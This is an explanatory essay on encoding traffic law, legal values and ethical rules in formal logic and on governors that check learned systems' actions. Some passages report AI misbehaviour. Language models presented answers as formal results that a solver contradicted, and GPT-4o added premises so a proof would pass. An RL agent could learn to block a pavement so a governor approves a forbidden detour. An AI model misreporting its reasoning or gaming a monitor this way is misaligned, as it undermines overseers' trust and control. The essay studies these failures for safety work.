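If neither of the conflicting rules has priority, the rules give no answer, and the rest of the software determines what the car does. Staying still would be a safe default here, but in a different conflict it could leave the car blocking an ambulance. If the wrong rule has priority, the program reaches an illegal action even though it reasons correctly from its rules.

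The logic can't determine which priority is right, so somebody who knows where each rule comes from has to decide. Specificity can't settle it, though lawyers often prefer a specific rule to a general one, because neither condition includes the other. A car can impede a fire engine with no school bus around, and it can meet a school bus that it isn't impeding. A better argument is that legislatures impose the duty to stop for a school bus, whereas keeping out of a bus's way was a design aim of the company.

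In the last row, the priority is right, but a remote assistant's false report, like the one in Austin, makes the program treat the condition for stopping as false. The rules then don't conflict, so the priority has no effect and the program follows the rule about clearing the way.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) deals with part of this problem by letting norms refer to what a machine believes. An engineer could write "do not proceed if you believe that the signals are showing" or, more cautiously, "do not proceed unless you believe that the signals are off". The cautious version keeps the car still if the camera image is unclear or the assistant hasn't answered. That version wouldn't have helped in Austin if the car adopted the assistant's answer as its belief.

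Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best decision given a machine's beliefs is also the best decision given the facts, provided that the norms depend only on those beliefs and the beliefs are true. A false report breaks the second condition. To guard against false reports, engineers need rules about evidence, such as requiring the car's own cameras to agree with the assistant before the car moves.

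Norms can also be given numerical weights instead of a strict order. In one example, an emergency vehicle approaching from behind obliges the car to move right. The penalty is 1 for breaking that norm and 2 for moving right when a cyclist is there.

- If there is a cyclist, moving costs 2 and staying costs 1, so the car should stay.
- If there is no cyclist, moving costs 0 and staying costs 1, so the car should move.
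- If the car can't tell, it assumes the worst for each option. Moving could cost 2 and staying costs 1, so it stays, perhaps holding up an ambulance for nobody's benefit.

Unlike a strict order, weights add up, so several minor norms can together outweigh a serious one. For example, breaking three norms of weight 1 counts as worse than breaking one of weight 2. To prevent this, engineers must give the serious norm a weight larger than the combined weight of the minor ones. The proposal is still theoretical, and Engesser and Ciabattoni list building and testing it as future work.

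Defeasible rules can also hide wrongdoing if engineers use them in the wrong place. A car that stays put for a school bus has not broken the norm about clearing the way, because a stronger norm defeated it. But entering the cycle lane breaks the norm against entering, even if the car then rightly signals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against a proposal to solve Chisholm's paradox with defeasible rules. If engineers encoded "signal when entering" as an exception to "stay out", the car's records would show every signalled entry as lawful.

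### Real traffic law

These examples have two or three norms each, while a traffic code has hundreds. Researchers have translated parts of several codes into logic. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) mentions German rules written in temporal logic, which can express the order of events, and Queensland's overtaking rules written in defeasible deontic logic. Experts write such translations by hand and must revise them whenever the law changes.

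Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tried to automate much of this work for China. They divided four national traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions. They drew up 227 tags that describe traffic scenes, such as "T-intersection", and labelled each provision with the relevant tags. A provision applies to a scene if the scene has all of the provision's tags. A language model then turns the applicable provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. Only the test of whether a provision applies is strictly formal, since the lists are ordinary text.

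The first test measured how well a language model could assign the tags. Without special training, the model found 96 percent of the correct tags, but only 19 percent of the tags it assigned were correct. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" even if the provision specified neither. With a trained prompt for each tag, it found 95 percent of the correct tags, and 76 percent of those it assigned were correct. The remaining errors could matter because a provision with a wrong extra tag would not apply to scenes that lacked that tag, even if the law covered them.

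The next test used 5,897 traffic scenarios from Chinese roads, which contained 896 distinct combinations of tags. Jian and colleagues compared the model's requirements with ones people had derived by hand, scoring the overlap in words from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.73 on what the car must do and 0.77 on what it must not do, against 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. However, shared words are a crude measure of legal accuracy. If the correct requirement was "keep below 30 km/h" and the model wrote "keep below 50 km/h", three of the four words would match and the score would be 0.75.

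Finally, they installed the system as a monitor in the cars at a national competition, where 20 autonomous driving systems drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The monitor found that 85 percent of the driving systems crossed lane markings illegally, such as double solid yellow lines, and more than half failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians at marked crossings. Experts confirmed these results. The 15 test scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so the figures don't measure how often the systems would break the law in everyday traffic. The trial does show that a program can check driving against a substantial body of real law while the car is moving.

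Checking driving programs against written rules can also reveal faults that the usual measures miss. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) provides automatic checks for the rules behind 34 traffic signs, along with 5,800 scenes in which to apply them. Some programs that did well at avoiding collisions and reaching the destination obeyed the signs poorly.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) encodes rules from the British Highway Code, including one about safe speed. A model trained to imitate expert drivers obeyed this rule every time in clear weather and on wet roads, but only 43.6 percent of the time on icy roads. The experts had also driven too fast on ice, so the model would have appeared to do well if compared with them.

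### Words with uncertain edges

H.L.A. Hart argued that legal rules have an open texture, meaning that their general terms clearly cover some cases and leave others uncertain. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a lorry, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they leave some for judges to decide. The woman chatting at the kerb, who may or may not be "waiting" to cross, is an uncertain case. The objection to putting law into logic is that an engineer has to settle such cases in advance, without a judge's authority.

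German law, for example, says that the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formula for "large enough", which is equivalent to

d = v²/2a − u²/2b + vt.

Here v is the car's speed, a is how hard it can brake, and t is its reaction time. The speed of the vehicle ahead is u, and b is how hard that vehicle can brake. Suppose both are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the car reacts in half a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead can brake equally hard, the required distance is

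25 − 25 + 10 = 10 metres.

If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it is

25 − 20 + 10 = 15 metres.

The statutory passage that the formula translates doesn't specify braking rates, so whoever chooses them decides whether a car following at 12 metres is breaking the law. The passage also contains the word "generally", which suggests that the legislature expected exceptions, but the formula leaves it out. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes unclear thresholds of this kind as a significant obstacle to detecting illegal driving.

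Leaving the rule for safe following distance out of the software doesn't avoid choosing a distance. A neural network that follows at 12 metres still relies on an assumption that 12 metres is enough, but nobody can read that assumption. With a formula, a regulator can see the assumed braking rates and replace them, and a court can rule that they were wrong. So although open texture is a good reason not to leave the final decision to engineers, it is a poor reason to prefer unwritten rules. The objection is stronger for duties such as "drive with due care", for which nobody has a plausible formula.

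Another reply is to let norms apply by degrees. Fuzzy logic assigns a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. This differs from a probability, which expresses uncertainty about whether the statement is true. A woman standing half-turned towards the road may be a borderline case of "waiting" even if the car's sensors have a full view of her. A woman hidden behind a van may clearly be waiting, although the sensors can't detect her.

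In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) give the example of a care robot that opens a user's curtains when she asks. The robot should refuse if she is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. The user rates how much each type of clothing contributes to being dressed, with 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, and 0.1 for items such as socks, and sets the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. In a T-shirt and trousers she scores 0.9, so the robot opens the curtains. In a T-shirt and socks she scores 0.5, so it keeps them closed unless she is highly distressed. The robot judges distress from signs such as her heart rate and blood pressure, taking her age into account.

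This approach lets the person affected decide what a vague word means, and she can see and change the numbers. It still has a sharp cut-off, since a score of 0.79 counts as undressed and 0.8 as dressed. The measurements can also mislead, because a user's heart may race for reasons other than distress. Degrees are more useful when the action can also vary by degrees. A robot that can only open the curtains or leave them closed needs a cut-off, but a car can slow down more when someone at the kerb more clearly counts as waiting.

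### Whether rules can capture morality

Moral particularists, most famously Jonathan Dancy, make a deeper objection. They argue that a consideration which favours an action in one situation may count against it in another, so no list of rules can capture what is right. A passenger's hurry is a reason to take the fastest route if she is in labour, but not if she is fleeing a robbery she committed. Defeasible rules can handle this case with an exception for robbers. Particularists will reply that the exceptions never end, and that people recognise new ones using judgement rather than rules.

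In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) accepts part of this criticism. Many programs in machine ethics contain rules such as "do not harm". A program with only that rule would classify surgery on a willing patient as wrong, and Olson doubts that people can list all their moral intuitions in advance.

Olson instead formalises a procedure, Immanuel Kant's test of whether a principle could be a universal law. In Olson's version, an action is permissible for a given purpose only if it would still achieve that purpose in a world where everyone with the same purpose did the same. Borrowing money on a false promise fails the test, because nobody would believe such promises in that world. Olson shows that the logic, given enough factual knowledge, can be used to judge three cases from Kant's ethics without built-in moral rules.

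The test gives mixed results in traffic. Pushing into a queue to save time fails, since nobody would save time if everyone pushed in. But driving past a stopped school bus to save time seems to pass, because it would save time even if every driver did it. Considering the circumstances might help, but Olson leaves them out for now because people could tailor the description of an action to get the verdict they want. A general procedure reduces the number of rules engineers have to write, but it can miss a well-known prohibition.

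A more modest reply is that traffic rules can be worth following even if they don't capture morality, because they let people predict one another. A cyclist can plan around cars that always leave 1.5 metres, but not around cars that each decide case by case how much room to leave. A particularist could accept rules for machines for this reason while still denying that the rules determine what is right.

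The drawback is that a car will sometimes follow a rule when breaking it would be better. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) considers a car that can't get past an obstruction without crossing a continuous line, which the rules forbid. A human driver might wait, check that the other lane is empty and go round. A car that never breaks the rule could be stuck indefinitely. Jian and colleagues also want future systems to have some way to depart from the rules when this is justified.

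If engineers write that exception into the software themselves, they are changing the law for their own cars. They can instead propose it to a regulator in exact terms, for example that a car may cross the line if the obstruction hasn't moved for 60 seconds and the opposite lane is clear for 100 metres. The regulator can then reject the exception or require 200 metres of clear lane.

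## Weighing values in legal reasoning with the LogiKEy framework

A regulator deciding whether to let cars cross a continuous line to get round an obstruction must weigh a quicker journey against the safety of oncoming traffic. Another regulator could accept the same facts and weigh the two values differently. Courts also rank values differently from one kind of case to another. Software with a single fixed ranking could therefore produce only some of the justifications that people in a plural society accept.

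Logicians also disagree about which logic best represents obligation. Standard deontic logic fails in the cycle-lane example, and the conditional logics that handle it have other drawbacks. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) expect the question to remain open for a long time. They therefore designed LogiKEy, a framework in which an engineer can replace the logic, or the legal theory written in it, without building new reasoning software. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's manifesto relies on LogiKEy for much of its symbolic reasoning, so results from LogiKEy help show whether engineers can produce and check legal reasons in practice.

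### Defining one logic inside another

LogiKEy has four layers. The bottom layer is higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and functions as well as about objects. In the second layer, an engineer defines a logic that suits the task, such as a deontic logic. The third layer is a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and the top layer applies the theory to a case. Only the bottom layer is fixed. If the theory gives an absurd result in a case, the engineer can change the theory or the logic it is written in.

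Most of this work uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. One of its tools, Sledgehammer, sends a statement to automatic theorem provers and reports a proof if they find one. Another, Nitpick, searches for a small imaginary situation in which the statement is false. It can also search for one in which all of a theory's assumptions are true, which would show that they don't contradict each other.

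Higher-order logic has no symbol for obligation, so the engineer has to define one. Logicians call each way things could be a "world". The statement "the car stops" becomes a function that returns "true" for the worlds in which the car stops. The engineer can then write standard deontic logic's definition of obligation, truth in all ideal worlds, as a formula:

(Op)(w) = for every world v, if v is ideal from the standpoint of w, then p(v).

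Suppose there are three worlds, and the car stops in two of them. The car ought to stop if only those two are ideal, but it has no such obligation if the third is ideal as well. One more line requires every world to have at least one ideal world, from which it follows that obligations never conflict.

This is called embedding a logic. A question about obligations then becomes a question about worlds, which existing theorem provers can work on. To switch to a conditional logic, the engineer replaces the definition with one based on Hansson's ranking of outcomes. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre needed about 30 lines of code for a logic of this kind. They also cite a proof that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

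They tried both logics on the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. They added a duty to keep lawfully processed data, as a customer agreement might require. They also assumed that a company had processed one man's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds, and then an obligation to kill someone called Mary. The conditional logic did not have this problem.

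Higher-order logic is so expressive that no program can settle every question in it, and a search may run indefinitely without finding an answer. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre report that this was often not a problem in their case studies. That is adequate for lawyers testing a theory, but not for a self-driving car that needs an answer within a second.

Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, add that relying on a single logic can hide assumptions from its users. For example, some mathematical libraries define any number divided by zero as zero, which shortens many proofs. Suppose a driving rule calculates the time to a collision by dividing the gap to the car ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. If both cars were travelling at the same speed, such a library would give a time of zero seconds, as if they were about to crash. Benzmüller,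 Kirchner and Pasetto accept that such conventions are useful, but want users to be able to see and revise them.

### Lomfeld's opposed values

*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020) bases its legal theory on a scheme that Lomfeld had developed by comparing arguments in legislation, court decisions and legal scholarship. The scheme has four basic values in two opposed pairs, and each value covers two legal principles.

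| Basic value | Opposed value | Legal principles |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Security | will (free choice), responsibility |
| Security | Freedom | stability, reliance |
| Utility | Equality | efficiency, gain |
| Equality | Utility | fairness, equity |

In this scheme, a legal rule states which principles outweigh others under certain conditions. For example, if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed, health security outweighs freedom of movement. Without those conditions, the preference need not hold. People who rank the values differently can express their preferences in the same vocabulary. However, Lomfeld claims only that the scheme covers the values used in Western law, so it may omit values that some people hold.

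Unlike the cost functions in driving software, the scheme does not need numbers, so lawyers do not have to state how many units of freedom a unit of security is worth. But a bare preference for security leaves open whether a tiny gain in security would justify locking down a whole country. Someone has to write further conditions to prevent that result.

### Pierson v. Post

In 1805 a New York court decided who owned a dead fox. Post had been hunting it with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued, and the court ruled for Pierson. The majority thought that pursuing a wild animal doesn't make it the pursuer's property, and that physical possession creates legal certainty. In Lomfeld's terms, the stability on Pierson's side outweighed Post's will to have the fox.

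Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld wrote the case for Pierson as a set of facts and rules. Post could dispute each part of it.

| Pierson's case | What Post could dispute |
|---|---|
| The fox roamed free and was nobody's pet, so the case concerns the taking of a wild animal. | A fox that a hunter is chasing with hounds no longer roams free. |
| Post chased the fox, which shows he intended to have it, so a ruling for him would promote his will. | The ruling would also promote efficiency, because hunters rid farms of foxes. |
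| Pierson caught the fox and so possessed it, which means that a ruling for him would promote stability. | Letting strangers seize hunted animals makes hunting less predictable. |
| When someone takes a wild animal, one party's stability outweighs the other's will. | Hunting needs a different preference. |
| The court must rule for exactly one of them. | The court could divide the fox's value. |

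The last objection is plausible. In 2002, two men both claimed a record-breaking baseball, and a California court ordered them to sell it and split the money.

The proof depends on what "outweighs" means. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld considered eight definitions and rejected four because they did not work well when several values were combined. Under the one they chose, stability outweighs will if, for every situation that respects Post's will, there is a better one that respects Pierson's stability. They also treat a ruling as recommended if the court makes it in every situation better than the present one. In those better situations, a party wins exactly when some still better situation respects the principle on that party's side.

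Suppose Post won in one of the better situations. There would then be a still better situation that respected his will, and an even better one that respected Pierson's stability. So Pierson would win as well. The court can't rule for both, so Post doesn't win in any of the better situations, and the program recommends ruling for Pierson.

Sledgehammer found a proof automatically and listed the assumptions it had used, so the losing side can see which assumptions it can contest. Nitpick then found a situation in which all the assumptions were true together. This check matters because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything, as the data protection example shows.

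Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld next wrote a case for Post. They left out the claim that the fox roamed free, added that Post was a professional hunter, and assumed that in hunting cases the values of will and efficiency together outweigh stability. The dissenting judge had used a similar argument about the damage foxes do to farms. Sledgehammer proved from these assumptions, which were again consistent, that the court should rule for Post. The theorem prover therefore shows only that each ruling follows from one party's assumptions, and a judge still has to choose between them.

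The program could recommend both rulings if someone gave it both parties' assumptions at once. Those assumptions can all be true in a situation that has no better alternative, where it is trivially true that Pierson wins in every better situation and that Post does too. Nitpick's search for a contradiction would not reveal this problem because the assumptions are consistent. The paper mentions a possible extra requirement, that every situation has a strictly better one, which would make the two recommendations incompatible.

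In *Conti v. ASPCA*, a parrot called Chester escaped from an animal welfare society and Conti caught it. The court ruled that the society could have it back. Conti had possession, just as Pierson did, but for a domestic animal the owner's reliance and continuing responsibility outweigh the stability that comes with possession. The same theory gives the right result in both cases because its preference between these values depends on the kind of animal.

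### Whether a few small cases are enough

Two court cases are little evidence that the method would work for a whole area of law. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld say their theory let them predict the outcomes, but they already knew the outcomes and had revised a central definition many times while testing it on these cases. A better test would be to write preferences based on some cases and then apply them to cases the authors had not read.

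They also simplified a good deal. Their code represents each principle as a pair of basic values, and it represents both stability and efficiency as security plus utility. The program therefore can't distinguish Post's argument that hunting helps farmers from an argument that ruling for Post would make the law more certain. Their rules are also not defeasible, so when two precedents conflict, neither can override the other. They acknowledge that realistic cases would need a way to handle conflicts and overruling. This limitation would matter more as the number of precedents grew.

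Other uses of LogiKEy suggest that it isn't restricted to animals. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre describe a larger project that formalised the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for universal rights, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) cites LogiKEy studies of mental privacy and the right to know. The checking is useful even in small studies. *Value-Oriented Legal Argumentation in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2021) reports that Isabelle/HOL exposed a mistake in other logicians' published definition of preference.

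### Translating text with language models

The examples are few partly because experts write them by hand. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested whether language models could translate arguments into formal logic. They wrote or adapted 103 short arguments, 47 of them about medical ethics. Each had premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking the two. A language model translated the argument into one of four logics embedded with LogiKEy, and Isabelle/HOL looked for a proof. If Isabelle/HOL found none, the model received the failed step and could revise the explanation up to three times.

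The table gives the share of arguments for which OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up with a valid proof.

| Logic | All 103 arguments | 47 on medical ethics | 10 on common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with no built-in obligations | 40% | 13% | 80% |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% | 77% | 50% |
| Conditional logic based on ranked worlds | 51% | 38% | 60% |
| Carmo and Jones's conditional logic | 75% | 83% | 50% |

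A DeepSeek model also did best overall with standard deontic logic, at 77 percent, and worst with first-order logic, at 43 percent. These results support LogiKEy's central idea that no single logic suits every task, although they come from only ten common-sense arguments. Both models were old by 2026, so newer ones might do much better.

A successful proof doesn't mean that the argument was good, because the model could add premises. In one example, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that the doctor ought to treat the patient anyway. The first proof failed. With Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o then made the proof succeed by adding the premise that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This is the judgement that a critic would dispute, for instance if the patient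 had refused the same treatment while healthy. The formal version lets the critic see the premise and object to it.

Real legal documents leave out many such premises. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) applied strict logic to 400 examples from a collection of confidentiality agreements in which annotators had marked whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it, or did neither. By that standard, 89 statements marked as following from a clause or contradicting it did neither. One clause covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but a program can't derive that until somebody adds the premise that speech is a form of disclosure.

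Wang and colleagues then had five language models translate an enlarged set of examples into logic. They compared the answers from a solver, a program that checks formulas mechanically, with the models' own answers when asked to reason from the same formulas. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83 percent of the time on its own and 74.5 percent with the solver. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 64 percent of the time on its own and 45 percent with the solver, which is below the 48 percent it would have scored by always answering "neither".

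The models did better on their own partly because they silently filled in missing premises. All five sometimes presented an answer as the result of formal reasoning when the solver gave a different one. A bank or court that wants a checked justification therefore has to run the solver rather than rely on a model's account of what the formulas imply. Even then, the justification is only as good as the translation, which Wang and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck.

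The facts of a case, like the law, have to be translated into a formal language. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for criminal cases in which two language-model agents with different roles extract the facts separately before a solver applies the statute. Using two agents could reveal a disputed fact, such as whether the fox roamed free, that a single agent would have resolved without flagging it.

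### Whether the person who encodes the law decides the case

Critics can object that this approach moves the decision from the judge to whoever writes the theory. *Pierson v. Post* supports their objection, since the program produced a ruling for whichever party had supplied the assumptions. Lomfeld also both created the value scheme and served as the legal expert who assessed whether the code represented the law adequately.

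Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, measured how much the encoding of a law depends on which language model writes it. Nine models each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions, with each tree leading to a yes or no answer. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common for a useful comparison, about half gave different answers in at least one possible case. Even trees with very similar structures could give different answers in many cases.

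One disagreement was about the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's race from their biometric data, which has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models interpreted the exception as covering any law-enforcement use, while four others interpreted it as covering such use only when the data had been lawfully acquired. The European Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also disagree with each other about the exception. The models were given only the text of each provision, so experts who also consulted guidelines and court rulings might agree more often.

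The critics are therefore right that encoding the law involves legal decisions. But a judge who writes an opinion in English makes the same decisions, and can make them less visibly. In the formal version, Post can point to the line that ranks stability above will, replace it, and show that the result changes. This makes the decision easier to contest if Post has a lawyer who can read the code. A rejected loan applicant usually won't have one, and a bank that writes its own encoding won't face a rival encoding unless a regulator or court requires one.

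With Vernie and Grabmair's method, a regulator could ask a bank and a consumer group to each encode the same lending law, and a solver could list the kinds of case in which the two encodings give different results. The regulator could then settle those cases before the bank's system decided any applications. But the comparison would miss any mistake that both sides had made. In a test about unfair contract terms, two models gave different results for a clause that a gym manager had improvised, which revealed an error in one of the encodings. Both also required a term to be drafted in advance to count as not individually negotiated, when under the law that is only one way for a term to qualify. Comparing the two could not reveal this shared error.

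## Checking a learned system's actions against explicit rules

After a bank and a consumer group agree on how to encode a lending law, something still has to make the bank's neural network comply with it. In Benzmüller and Lomfeld's manifesto, the governor does this.

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist, and the law requires cars to leave 1.5 metres when overtaking. A governor could work like this:

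1. The learned system proposes an action, in this case a path that passes the cyclist at 80 centimetres.
2. A model describes the situation in symbols. It turns the camera images and the proposed path into statements such as "there is a cyclist ahead" and "the gap would be 0.8 metres".
3. A program applies the rules to these statements and derives that the car must not take the path.
4. The governor passes the action, replaces it or refuses it. Here it might substitute a path with a gap of 1.5 metres, or refuse to overtake, so that the car stays behind the cyclist.
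5. The governor records the facts, the rule and the result.

We learn more from a record of a refusal than from a record of an approval. If the governor refuses the path because the gap is too small, the recorded rule is what kept the car behind the cyclist, so the recorded reason is faithful. If the governor approves a path, the record shows only why it didn't intervene, and the learned system's reason for proposing the path may be unknown.

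### Early governors

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a governor that checks an armed robot's proposed use of lethal force against a set of constraints. If the constraints do not permit the force, the governor blocks it and notifies the planning software, so that the robot can look for another way to carry out its mission. It also shows the operator which constraint was at issue.

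Alan Winfield and his colleagues gave robots a system that simulates the outcome of each possible action, then uses safety and ethical rules to filter out the actions with bad outcomes. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) calls this a consequence engine. In an experiment reported in 2014, a small robot used it to head off a second robot, which stood in for a person and was about to drive into a hole. When two such robots needed saving, the first robot often dithered between them and saved neither.

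The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had a program learn an eldercare robot's ethical principle from examples. The robot reminded patients to take their medicine, and if a patient refused, it had to choose between accepting the refusal, asking again later and alerting a doctor. Ethicists had agreed on the right answer in a set of such cases, and the program searched for a rule about harm, benefit and the patient's autonomy that gave the same answers. People could read the rule, but the examples covered only one narrow kind of dilemma.

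### Supervising agents that learn from rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning does whatever has earned it the most reward, which may include breaking norms. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a "normative supervisor" to prevent this. At each step, the supervisor lists the facts of the agent's situation, adds the norms in defeasible deontic logic, and passes both to a theorem prover. The supervisor then removes the actions that the norms forbid, and the agent takes the best remaining one.

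*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tested the supervisor on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, with one ghost on a grid of fifteen squares. Winning earned 500 points, and eating the ghost at the right moment earned another 200. Nothing in the norms referred to this bonus. Under them, Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and a ghost counted as a person. The prover had to combine these norms to conclude that Pac-Man must not eat the ghost.

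Neufeld used the supervisor either to filter the agent's actions during play or to penalize the agent during training whenever it broke a norm. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Penalties in training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
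| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone enforced the norm but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had never learned to win without eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns only at the gate that it may not use a private road, and has to turn back when it could have taken another route from the start. Penalties alone prevented about five-sixths of the violations. The agent with both the filter and the penalties played best. It ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as the ghost became edible.

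These results support Benzmüller and Lomfeld's suggestion that engineers should train the learned system on the norms as well as put a governor around it. But they come from a tiny game in which the supervisor could read the facts directly from the game.

This experiment also gave every violation the same penalty. Neufeld points out that this fails for duties that arise only after an agent has broken another duty. A car that signalled as it entered the cycle lane would receive the same penalty as one that didn't, so the car would have no incentive to signal. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports case studies in which a different system of penalties handles such duties. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead builds obligations into the procedure the agent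 uses to improve its behaviour, but does not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

An agent that trains under norms may also learn to get around them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and considers Neufeld's training method prone to it. The agent could, for example, exploit exceptions. Suppose a delivery robot may use the cycle lane if something is blocking the pavement. If the cycle lane is faster, the robot could learn to block the pavement with a bin. The governor would then approve the detour because the exception applies.

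Batzorig and colleagues object more generally that governors check single actions or short plans, although many small departures from the norms can add up to unacceptable behaviour. They propose keeping a running total of these departures. This would help with the delivery robot only if somebody had also written a norm against blocking the pavement.

### Separating moral reasons from goals

When engineers train norms and goals into the same network, nobody can tell which produced a given decision. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose separating the two. Their design, called GRACE, has a "moral module" that uses written reasons to work out which types of action are permissible. A "decision-making module", which contains the learned system, then picks the action that best serves its goal within those limits, and a "guard"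 checks that the action is of a permitted type. A moral advisor, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, can object to what the system did and say which reason it missed.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant built on a language model. Its two initial rules are to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Only the privacy rule applies, since his location is private. No rule mentions danger, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

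One correction can affect many other cases. The new rule might make the assistant override a patient's privacy whenever it predicts any harm, even if the patient has only mentioned going for a run with a sore knee. The advisor could correct that too, but perhaps only after the assistant had reported someone unnecessarily.

In a second message, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule to report the risk now conflicts with the rule to follow his wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the learned system chooses. The guard can still block a call for help if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

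GRACE thus leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the part of the system that nobody can read. Jahn and colleagues see some advantage in this, since a learned system can estimate how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. But the written reasons would justify either choice, so they couldn't explain why the assistant chose as it did. For a conflict this serious, it would be better if the assistant had to consult a person.

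The paper reports no measurements. Two proof-of-concept programs exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues still plan to test how much the moral limits reduce performance, how reliably the system follows them, and whether it can learn from real human advisors.

### Enforcing rules on a care robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a governor called SLEEC@run.time, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules it enforces, and measured its performance. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre.

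The robot has nine rules, each with a default and possible exceptions. For instance, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why the patient can't eat yet. But if the patient's glucose is low, the robot gives them an approved snack and tells a nurse.

One part of the governor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient has low glucose". A second applies the rules and outputs what the robot must do, and a third converts this into tasks that override the robot's existing plans. The governor can therefore order actions as well as block them, as many norms require a machine to act. Staff can load new rules while the robot is running.

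De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 random combinations of conditions. It selected the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104.

These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good, because the expected actions came from the rules themselves. The exercise rule illustrates the difference. If a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, with three exceptions:

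- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages the patient.
- If it has already done that, it asks how the patient wants to continue.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

An exception takes effect only if the conditions of all the exceptions above it are also true. Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then has a painful knee. The exception about too few repetitions doesn't apply, so the robot never checks the one about physical problems. It shows the next exercise, and the tests would count this as correct.

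De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary software to deal with severe problems. Both the rule and the software could still miss a moderately painful knee. Anyone who reads the rule carefully can find this gap, but the four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics in computing-related fields, and a physiotherapist might have been more likely to think of a patient with a painful knee.

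The tests also left out perception. A test program supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to recognise a patient in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet implement time limits such as the minute's rest.

### A supervisor that lets a car cross the line

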